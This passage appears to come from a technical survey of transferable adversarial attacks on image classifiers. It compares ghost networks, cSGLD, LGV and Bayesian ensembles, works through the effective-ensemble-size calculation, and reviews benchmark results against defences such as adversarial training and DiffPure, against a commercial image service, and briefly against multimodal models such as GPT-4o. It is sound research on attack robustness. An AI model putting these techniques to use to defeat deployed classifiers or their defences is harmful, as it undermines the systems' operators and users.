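The fifteen copies did almost as well as five independent networks for about a third of the training. The abstract of the 2022 version puts the saving higher, at 2.4 exaflops of training computation for a 94% success rate, where an independent ensemble would need 11.6. (An exaflop here is a billion billion arithmetic operations.)

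The figure of 11.6 exaflops for the independent ensemble looks like an error. By interpolation, Gubri and colleagues found that cSGLD's copies matched 4.91 independent networks under the Euclidean limit, and 4.91 times cSGLD's 2.36 exaflops is 11.6. But this counts 225 epochs for each independent network, when each took 130. The paper's table gives a ratio of 2.84, which puts the independent ensemble at about 6.7 exaflops. cSGLD's saving is therefore closer to threefold than fivefold, which is still large.

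cSGLD trains a network from scratch and needs the training images, so an attacker can't use it to perturb a finished network. Its copies were also significantly less diverse than independently trained networks when Fort and colleagues compared them in *Deep Ensembles* (2019), using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The learning-rate cycles do seem to matter for attacks, though. On ImageNet in 2022, cSGLD's transfer rate rose mainly when training moved on to a new cycle, and much less with extra copies from the same cycle.

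Both the source and the target in the table are ResNet-50s. The picture is less favourable when the target has another design. In 2022, Gubri and colleagues also made attacks on CIFAR-10 from a PreResNet-110, a residual network with 110 layers, using I-FGSM with a pixel limit of 4. The last column below is the share of the gain from three additional independent networks that cSGLD recovered:

| Target model | One network | cSGLD copies | Four independent networks | Share of gain |
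|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-110 | 72.7% | 88.7% | 92.0% | 83% |
| WideResNet | 47.6% | 63.0% | 72.6% | 61% |
| VGG-16 | 22.3% | 26.3% | 38.2% | 25% |

Four independent networks took four times as much training as the cSGLD run. Most of that extra training was unnecessary for attacking a target similar to the source, but against VGG-16 it made attacks considerably more successful than those using the copies.

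VGG-16 surrogates did not follow this pattern. In the same 2022 tests, cSGLD recovered only 14% of the gain against VGG-16 itself, but it beat four independently trained VGG-16s against PreResNet-110, 67.0% to 52.6%. Variety alone is unlikely to explain the PreResNet-110 result. The cyclical run probably also produced better surrogates, as other changes to training do.

### How many independent networks a cheap method matches

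The interpolation that Gubri and colleagues used comes from research on prediction. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues measured how many independently trained networks it takes to predict as well as an ensemble that needs less compute. For most of the popular methods, an ensemble of dozens of members only matched a few independent networks. Dropout was among the weakest methods. SWAG did better, and methods that restart training in cycles did better still on CIFAR.

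Gubri and colleagues judged ensembles by attack success instead of prediction quality. If the target model has the same architecture and training method as the independent networks, it is another sample from the same population, so a large enough independent ensemble is the natural benchmark. The 2022 results for ResNet-50s, including those from the LGV study, can be roughly compared because they all use I-FGSM with 50 steps, a perturbation budget of 4 and a separately trained ResNet-50 as the target.

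| Method | Its source model alone | With the method | Independent networks matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise, LGV study | 45.3% | 60.6% | 1.2 |
| Ghost networks, LGV study | 45.3% | 63.9% | 1.4 |
| Ghost networks, cSGLD study | 47.8% | 67.0% | 1.6 |
| cSGLD | – | 90.8% | 4.3 |
| LGV | 45.3% | 95.4% | between 5 and 15 |

The figures for noise and ghosts are interpolated between the results for one and two independent networks in the earlier table. They are probably a little low, because the source models here were weaker than the single network in that table, which reached 57.8%. In 2022 a second independent network added 16.5 points to the first. Weight noise added 15.3 points to its source model, and ghosts added 18.6 and 19.2. By this measure, fifty noisy copies or fifty ghosts add about as much as one extra trained network.

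LGV matched far more independently trained models, but that count applies to only one target architecture. A mixed ensemble might do much better against Inception v3, which LGV fooled far less often.

These counts reflect both the variety among members and the quality of each one. In 2020, Ashukha and colleagues found one case on CIFAR-10 where about 70 networks from cyclical training matched 100 independent ones, which variety alone can't explain if the independent networks are equally good. They suspected that the independent networks had trained too little. A single copy of the flat ResNet-50 of 2023 also had a much higher transfer rate than an ordinary ResNet-50, so it would count as several networks on this scale.

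In the 2022 CIFAR-10 tests, cSGLD reached 92.4% under the Euclidean limit, while fifteen independent networks reached 62.1%. On average, 59% of the image gradients on the independent networks were numerically zero, compared with 3% on the cSGLD copies, so the attack often had no gradient to follow. Under the pixel limit, cSGLD matched only 3.8 independent networks.

How close a virtual ensemble comes can also depend on the measure. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019), which introduced SWAG, reported that one SWAG model gave the correct CIFAR-100 labels a higher likelihood than three independent networks did, and came close to five. Likelihood rewards well-calibrated confidence, and Ashukha and colleagues argued in 2020 that such comparisons are unreliable unless every model's confidence is first rescaled optimally. Likelihood doesn't measure how well attacks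 transfer, with or without this rescaling.

### How much depends on the random start

All members of a ghost or noise ensemble derive from one random initialization. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, measured how much an attack depends on it. They trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same images and method, changing only the initial weights. They used two as surrogates and the other hundred as targets.

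In a 2021 experiment, researchers made 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 photographs on each surrogate, using the same attack settings for each matching pair. The two examples in a pair had the same result on a given target 80% of the time for untargeted attacks and 82% of the time for targeted ones.

Most of that agreement came from examples that fooled no target. When Katzir and Elovici left these out, the figures fell to 27% and 14%. The two untargeted figures together imply that nearly three quarters of the comparisons involved such examples. Among the examples that fooled at least one target, changing the surrogate's random start usually changed the result.

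Some of the remaining agreement probably arises because some photographs are easier to attack than others. In a 2021 experiment with the same kind of network, the share of targets fooled varied less among examples made from the same photograph (standard deviation 0.19) than among all examples (0.45).

The study's attack may exaggerate the effect. It moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and leaves the image very close to it, so a slightly different boundary in the target can undo the attack. I-FGSM keeps raising the loss after the image has crossed the boundary, so its results would presumably depend less on the starting weights. Still, the starting weights evidently matter, and Fort and colleagues found in 2019 that they contribute more variety than the random order of the training images does.

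Katzir and Elovici concluded that an attacker can't predict whether a particular example will fool a particular target. Their test would also work on ghost networks. If two ghosts of one VGG-19 agreed much more than 27% of the time, after the same exclusion, they would share something that separate training changes.

### The effective number of members

A small calculation shows why shared errors limit an ensemble. Write the gradient of member k at one pixel as

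gₖ = u + s + mₖ

Here u is the part that trained networks generally share, which makes attacks transfer. The term s is the source model's own error, which every member inherits, and mₖ is the zero-mean part that the random change adds to member k. We assume s and mₖ are independent, with variances V_s and V_m.

Each member's error is s + mₖ, with variance V = V_s + V_m. The errors of two members have the correlation r = V_s / V, because s is all they have in common. Averaging N members shrinks only the second part:

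variance of the average error = V_s + V_m / N = V · (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

With N members whose errors were the same size but completely independent, the variance would be V/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of members:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Correlation r | Ten members | A hundred members | Upper limit, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
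| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |

When the correlation between members is 0.5, adding ninety more increases the ensemble's effective size by less than a fifth of one independent member. Similarly, on CIFAR-10 in 2022, adding SWAG samples stopped helping reliably after about seventeen. Gubri and colleagues suspected that the samples were correlated.

Real attacks don't follow this illustration closely, because they use the sign of the gradient and move the image between steps, and the correlations vary from pixel to pixel. The cosine between two members' gradients doesn't give r, because the useful shared part u also raises the cosine. Independently trained networks don't have r = 0 either, since they share errors that come from the training photographs or a common architecture.

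Ghosts and noisy copies beat their source models, so the perturbations must also reduce s, probably by steering the attack away from sharp peaks in the loss. Without that reduction, the calculation implies that a virtual ensemble can never beat its source model. If V_s and V_m are both 1, the source model's error has a variance of 1 and the average of ten perturbed members has a variance of 1.1. Averaging ten separately trained networks with errors the size of the source's would bring the variance down to 0.1.

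Averaging gradients over perturbed copies of one model removes only the errors that are sensitive to small changes in the weights. Suppose the source model relies on a background texture that most other networks ignore, and still relies on it after every perturbation. Every member's gradient then favors changing that texture, and averaging over more perturbations will not remove the error. A network trained from another random start may not rely on the texture.

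## How much diversity an attack needs

Every member of a virtual ensemble inherits the source model's errors. These errors do little harm to an attack when the target model shares them, as another ResNet-50 often does, but they weaken it more against a network of a different design. How much diversity an attack needs therefore depends on how much the target differs from the source. It also depends on whether the attacker wants any wrong label or a specific one.

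### Near and distant targets

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is the widest comparison so far. They altered 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16, using ten steps and, by default, momentum, then tried the results on thirteen models. Four are convolutional networks: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3. Four are transformers: ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. The other five are defences:

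- AT, a network that went through adversarial training
- HGD, which removes noise from the image before classifying it
- RS, or randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote
- NRP and DiffPure, which rebuild the image first, DiffPure with a diffusion model

The attacks started either from ResNet-50 or from all four convolutional networks together, so only the transformers and the defences were unseen in both cases. These are averages of the published rates over each group:

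| Attack | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences | Last nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 27.7% |
| Ghost networks | 66.5% | 24.7% | 34.5% | 30.1% |
| Skip Gradient Method | 64.9% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 34.4% |
| LGV | 91.2% | 44.6% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| MI-FGSM on four architectures | attacked directly | 54.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
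| Bayesian attack | 98.6% | 71.0% | 56.6% | 63.0% |

Ghost networks gained 17 points over the plain attack on the other convolutional networks, but only 2 on the transformers and 3 on the defences. LGV gained 42, 22 and 13 points on the same three groups. Attacking three more architectures along with ResNet-50 added 24.5 points on the nine distant targets. Ghost networks achieved about a tenth of that gain and LGV about two thirds, while the Bayesian attack gained well over 24.5 points.

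The ghost figure may be too low. Ghosts raised the rate on every unseen target except Swin, where it fell from 28.1% to 9.9%. The 9.9% may be a misprint for 39.9%, which would fit the neighbouring values and raise the average over the nine unseen targets from 30.1% to 33.5%. But Wang and colleagues' overall average for ghosts, 43.9%, works out only with 9.9%, so any mistake must have happened before they averaged. Even with the higher value, ghosts would provide only about a quarter of the gain from three more architectures.

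Some of these rows may also have used only one source model, although the table's caption lists all four convolutional networks as sources for every ensemble attack. The plain ensemble fooled each of its four surrogates at least 99.4% of the time. The ghost attack fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time but Inception v3 only 51.6%, so it appears to have used ResNet-50 alone. LGV fooled Inception v3 80.6% of the time, which suggests that it had one source as well.

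The Bayesian attack could have used one source network or all four, since it fooled all four at least 96.5% of the time. One source is quite plausible, because in 2023 the attack had already reached high rates on VGG-19 and Inception v3 from a single ResNet-50 with half the budget. If it used four, its 63.0% shows a better way of using four networks, but not whether they can be replaced.

The averages hide large differences between defences. Going from one convolutional architecture to four raised the success rate on HGD from 17.9% to 63.0%, but on AT only from 40.6% to 43.4%. Even I-FGSM, the weakest attack, scored 39.7% on AT. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, so most of these successes are probably photographs that AT misclassifies without any attack.

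### Is a lack of diversity to blame?

Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of self-ensembles such as ghost networks largely to limited diversity among the members. Ghost networks perform worse than the other ensemble attacks, and the shrinking gains on distant targets fit this explanation. But the benchmark measures success rates rather than diversity, and the rest of the table fits the explanation less well.

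The Bayesian attack is the main evidence against diversity deciding the ranking of ensemble attacks. It ranked first, yet it makes its members by adding noise with a separate spread for each weight, which gave the least diverse of the five kinds of ensemble that Fort and colleagues compared in 2019. Its advantage more likely comes from the fine-tuning, which makes the network at the centre a better surrogate.

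Wang and colleagues also conclude that averaging the surrogates with equal weights is suboptimal, and that methods which reweight them or regularise their gradients do better. Their own figures hardly support this. Four such methods attacked the same four networks:

| Way of combining four networks | Last nine targets |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 52.2% |
| AdaEA, which reweights the surrogates and filters out conflicting gradients | 52.6% |
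| SMER, which attacks them in turn with learned weights | 51.7% |
| SVRE, which reduces the variance between their gradients | 51.4% |
| CWA, which seeks flat optima that the surrogates share | 43.2% |

The best of these methods gained 0.4 points. All four surrogates are convolutional, so their gradients may not conflict enough for the methods to help much.

### Tuning a single surrogate

Two attacks that tune one ResNet-50 did better than every ensemble in the benchmark. Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT) reached 66.7% on the nine distant targets, and the Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) reached 82.2%.

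AWT tunes the surrogate's weights on adversarial examples, so an attacker with a leaked network but no training set could presumably use it. The tuning is meant to make the model smoother and the maximum flatter. AWT fooled the four transformers 74.5% of the time on average and the defences 60.5%.

DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack. It adds a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

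classification loss + distance between ∇ₓ log p_model(x | y) and ∇ₓ log p_data(x | y)

Here p_data(x | y) is the density of real photographs of class y, which is high for typical ones, and p_model(x | y) is the density implied by the classifier. The gradient of the log density points towards images more typical of the class. If the two gradients match, an attacker who moves against the surrogate's gradient also moves the image away from real photographs of its class. That should help fool any classifier trained on such photographs, whatever its design. Wang, Mo and colleagues used the same idea in 2024 to justify the Skip Gradient Method.

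The tuning cost DRA a little on its own source model, which it fooled 94.3% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the plain attack. Elsewhere the gains were large, above all on the defences that more architectures had barely affected:

| Target | Four architectures | AWT | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 32.2% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| AT | 43.4% | 50.5% | 70.8% |
| RS | 31.4% | 44.9% | 85.7% |
| DiffPure | 20.6% | 49.2% | 75.3% |

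One network can also attack other models well without any tuning. MEF, which looks for a flat maximum by sampling neighbouring images, averaged 69.7% on the nine targets from an unmodified ResNet-50. OPS, which accumulates gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed images, averaged 87.7%, more than DRA.

The attacks in these comparisons did not all use the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues fixed the number of steps at ten, but an attack may compute one gradient per step or many. DRA's fine-tuning also needs real photographs, because an attacker has no other way to estimate their density. Still, an untargeted attack can clearly reach distant targets with a single surrogate model if that model is good enough or the attack varies the image enough.

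### Strength and diversity in theory

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) theoretically analyzes the balance between good members and varied ones. It defines a transferability error, which is small when an adversarial example transfers well, and splits it into a vulnerability term, a diversity term and constants. Vulnerability is high when the ensemble as a whole has a high loss on the image, and diversity is the variance of the members' predictions. Raising either vulnerability or diversity lowers the error.

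The model for this result is the bias-variance decomposition from statistics, which shows the idea most simply for a squared loss. Let f_k be the probability that member k gives to the correct label of the altered image, and let f̄ be the average over the members. The loss is (f_k − 1)², and

average of (f_k − 1)² = (f̄ − 1)² + average of (f_k − f̄)²

Suppose two members both assign the correct label a probability of 0.2. The average loss is 0.64, all of it from vulnerability. If one assigns 0 and the other 0.4, the average probability is the same, but the average loss is 0.68, and 0.04 of that comes from diversity.

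The paper also describes a trade-off between the two terms, and the example shows why there must be one. A very strong attack on its own ensemble leaves the members no room to disagree, because the loss reaches its maximum of 1 only when every member's probability is 0.

Diversity here means disagreement among the models about the altered image, whereas Li and colleagues measured it on clean photographs in 2020. The Skip Gradient Method produces no such disagreement, so its gains must come from leading the attack to a better image.

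The theorem supports choosing members that are both strong and diverse, but it doesn't specify how much of one is worth trading for the other against a particular target. In the benchmark, at least, attacks that made the surrogate stronger rose further in the ranking than ghosts, which made it more varied.

### Adding more real networks

Under the scaling law that Liu and colleagues fitted in 2024, attack success grows with the logarithm of the number of real surrogates, so each doubling adds the same amount. They found that adding surrogates also helps against defended classifiers and multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. They reported success rates above 90% on closed models such as GPT-4o.

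Yang and colleagues gained 20.6 points by going from four surrogates to twenty (2.3 doublings), or about 9 points per doubling. In the 2026 benchmark, going from one architecture to four added about 12 points per doubling on the distant targets. The two tests used different targets, so the agreement is only rough, but it gives a sense of how much adding real networks helps.

Virtual members add little on this scale. In the 2022 tests on another ResNet-50, ghosts of one ResNet-50 were equivalent to 1.4 to 1.6 trained networks, which is half to two thirds of one doubling. An attacker can't reach the next doubling by drawing more ghosts, because the inherited error caps the effective number of members. Adding trained networks does allow further doublings, at least up to the 64 networks that Liu and colleagues tried in 2024.

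### Virtual members on top of real ones

Virtual members might add nothing for an attacker who already has several architectures. In untargeted attacks, the tests mostly show otherwise.

Li and colleagues had found large average gains in 2020 from adding ghosts to five networks of different designs, with a sixth as the target. The gains varied from one target to another. For the adversarially trained targets, all six networks served as surrogates:

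| Target | I-FGSM | with ghosts | MI-FGSM | with ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.1% | 80.2% | 79.3% | 87.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 46.6% | 60.2% | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Inception v4 | 50.9% | 67.8% | 66.6% | 79.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 15.9% | 25.8% | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 13.7% | 21.4% | 26.2% | 32.7% |

When ResNet-50 was the target, two deeper ResNets remained among the surrogates, so the attack already did well and ghosts added 9 points under I-FGSM. Against Inception v4 they added 17. In the same year's single-source test, ten ghosts of ResNet-50 had added only 7. If ghosts supplied only the variety that different architectures do, they should have helped less once those architectures were present. They probably also keep the attack from overfitting to each surrogate's exact weights, which using five architectures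 does not prevent. Part of the difference, though, arises because gaining points is easier from a rate of 50% than from 16%.

Against strong defences the benefit was smaller. In the 2020 replay of the 2017 attack competition, the winning entry attacked eight networks at once, with a budget drawn at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. The 6 points that ghosts added on average came almost entirely from two of the three defences:

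| Defence | Winning attack | with ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| TsAIL | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| iyswim | 43.2% | 52.3% |
| Anil Thomas | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The strongest defence hardly noticed the ghosts, just as AT hardly responded to extra convolutional networks in the 2026 benchmark.

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, tested checkpoints in the same role. They used four surrogates, two small transformers and two convolutional networks, with a budget of 8. They gave the checkpoint attack seven copies of each network from its training run, which made 28 surrogates. The table shows average rates on nine transformers and eight convolutional networks, in that order:

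| Basic attack | Four networks, averaged | 28 checkpoints | SMER on four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.3% / 27.6% | 32.9% / 42.3% | 32.6% / 38.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 39.3% / 46.3% | 50.5% / 55.0% | 48.4% / 54.3% |
| MI-FGSM with DI | 50.0% / 63.5% | 60.3% / 69.0% | 72.1% / 78.5% |

The checkpoints added 10 to 13 points on transformers. On convolutional networks, they added 15 points to the weakest attack but only 5.5 to the strongest, which already resized the image at random. On four adversarially trained targets, the strongest attack gained about 3 points on average.

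Going from four surrogates to 28 is 2.8 doublings. By Yang and colleagues' rough figure, the same increase with separate networks might have added 25 points, so the checkpoints gave perhaps half as much.

With only four networks, SMER matched or nearly matched the checkpoints on transformers, and clearly beat them once the attack transformed the image. In the 2026 benchmark, by contrast, SMER did no better than plain averaging. A likely reason for the difference is that Zou and colleagues mixed transformers with convolutional networks, whose gradients differ more, so how an attack combines them matters more.

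Their own attack, NAMEA, reached 58.7% on transformers with MI-FGSM, also with four networks. At each step it collects gradients from the regions of the image that the surrogates rely on and, separately, from the regions they ignore. It runs sixteen inner updates of each kind in each of ten steps, or 320 gradients, compared with 280 for an attack on all 28 checkpoints. For similar computation, NAMEA with four varied networks did better than an attack that added 24 related checkpoints. It also avoids the computation and storage needed to train four networks and keep their checkpoints, which Zou and colleagues describe as huge.

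### When the attacker chooses the label

A targeted attack depends much more on its surrogates than an untargeted one does. Many directions can move an image out of its class, but making a different network output "teapot" requires features that this network also associates with teapots.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, ran both kinds of attack in the same setting, with a budget of 16 and 400 steps. Their paper introduced RAP, the search for a flat maximum around the image, and a variant, RAP-LS, that begins the search after 100 steps. They combined it with MTDI, which joins momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing, and with MTDAI, which also blends in images of other classes. The single surrogate was ResNet-50, and the ensemble added DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3. These are the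 2022 success rates:

| Attack | Surrogates | Targeted, Inception-ResNet v2 | Targeted, ViT | Untargeted, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTDI | one | 14.8% | 0.4% | 27.9% |
| MTDI | four | 65.7% | 2.8% | 46.2% |
| MTDAI | one | 58.4% | 3.3% | 45.5% |
| MTDAI | four | 88.8% | 16.8% | 70.7% |
| MTDAI with RAP-LS | one | 70.4% | 7.4% | 60.2% |
| MTDAI with RAP-LS | four | 90.4% | 27.8% | 84.6% |

Adding three surrogates with different convolutional architectures more than quadrupled MTDI's targeted success rate on Inception-ResNet v2. Targeted success on ViT rose by a similar factor, but it started so low that even the best attack failed nearly three times out of four. The same four surrogates were enough for an untargeted attack on ViT.

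The choice of source model mattered as much as the number of models. In 2022, targeted MTDI examples made on ResNet-50 caused DenseNet-121 to predict the chosen label 74.9% of the time. Those made on Inception v3 did so only 4.1% of the time, although untargeted examples from Inception v3 fooled DenseNet-121 85.7% of the time.

Ghost networks did help in this setting. Qin and colleagues rebuilt them for their own ResNet-50, with the original scaling range, and measured targeted success in 2022:

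| Attack from ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTDI | 74.9% | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| with ghosts | 85.9% | 80.7% | 24.9% |
| with RAP-LS | 88.5% | 81.5% | 33.2% |
| with both | 89.6% | 87.7% | 49.7% |

On Inception v3, ghosts added 14 points, RAP-LS added 22, and the two together added 39. The gains from changing the model and from flattening the loss around the image therefore overlapped little here, whereas in 2023 ghosts had gained little on a network with flat weights. Ghosts also need only the original 400 gradients per image, while RAP-LS, as published, computes eight more on each of the last 300 steps, for a total of 2,800.

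These results are hard to reconcile with the 2025 test in *RaPA*, where ghosts of a ResNet-50 did worse than random image transformations alone. The sixteen targets there included transformers and CLIP, while all three targets in the 2022 test were convolutional, so larger differences between surrogate and target could explain part of the disagreement. They can't explain why ghosts would lower the average, and different choices of Λ or different implementations may also contribute. Ghosts probably help targeted attacks on networks similar to the surrogate, but this hasn't been shown for dissimilar ones.

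Virtual members also helped less when added to several real networks in targeted attacks. In *RaPA*, masking five networks produced only a small gain.

In the 2026 benchmark, L2T, which searches for the best combination of image transformations at every step, used one ResNet-50 and 300 steps. It made the four transformers output the chosen label 73.7% of the time on average, but succeeded only 0.2% of the time on AT and never on RS. OPS was the exception, with 45.2% on AT and 36.3% on RS, though it reached only 19.7% on an ordinary VGG-16.

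Attacks made with one surrogate also worked on a commercial system. In 2022, Qin and colleagues used ResNet-50 to alter 500 photographs and submitted them to Google's image recognition service. They counted an attack as successful if the chosen label, or one close in meaning, was among the ten labels the service returned, which is much easier than controlling the top label. MTDAI succeeded on 232 photographs, and adding RAP-LS raised that to 342.

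Targeted attacks succeed more reliably when the attacker can send the target even a few queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) uses twenty surrogates and adjusts their weights according to the target's responses, so the attacker searches over twenty weights instead of all the pixels. Its successful targeted attacks took three queries on average, at least thirty times fewer than earlier query attacks needed. The method relies on surrogates whose gradients point in different directions. Reweighting ghosts of one network would change the image much less, because their gradients are so similar.
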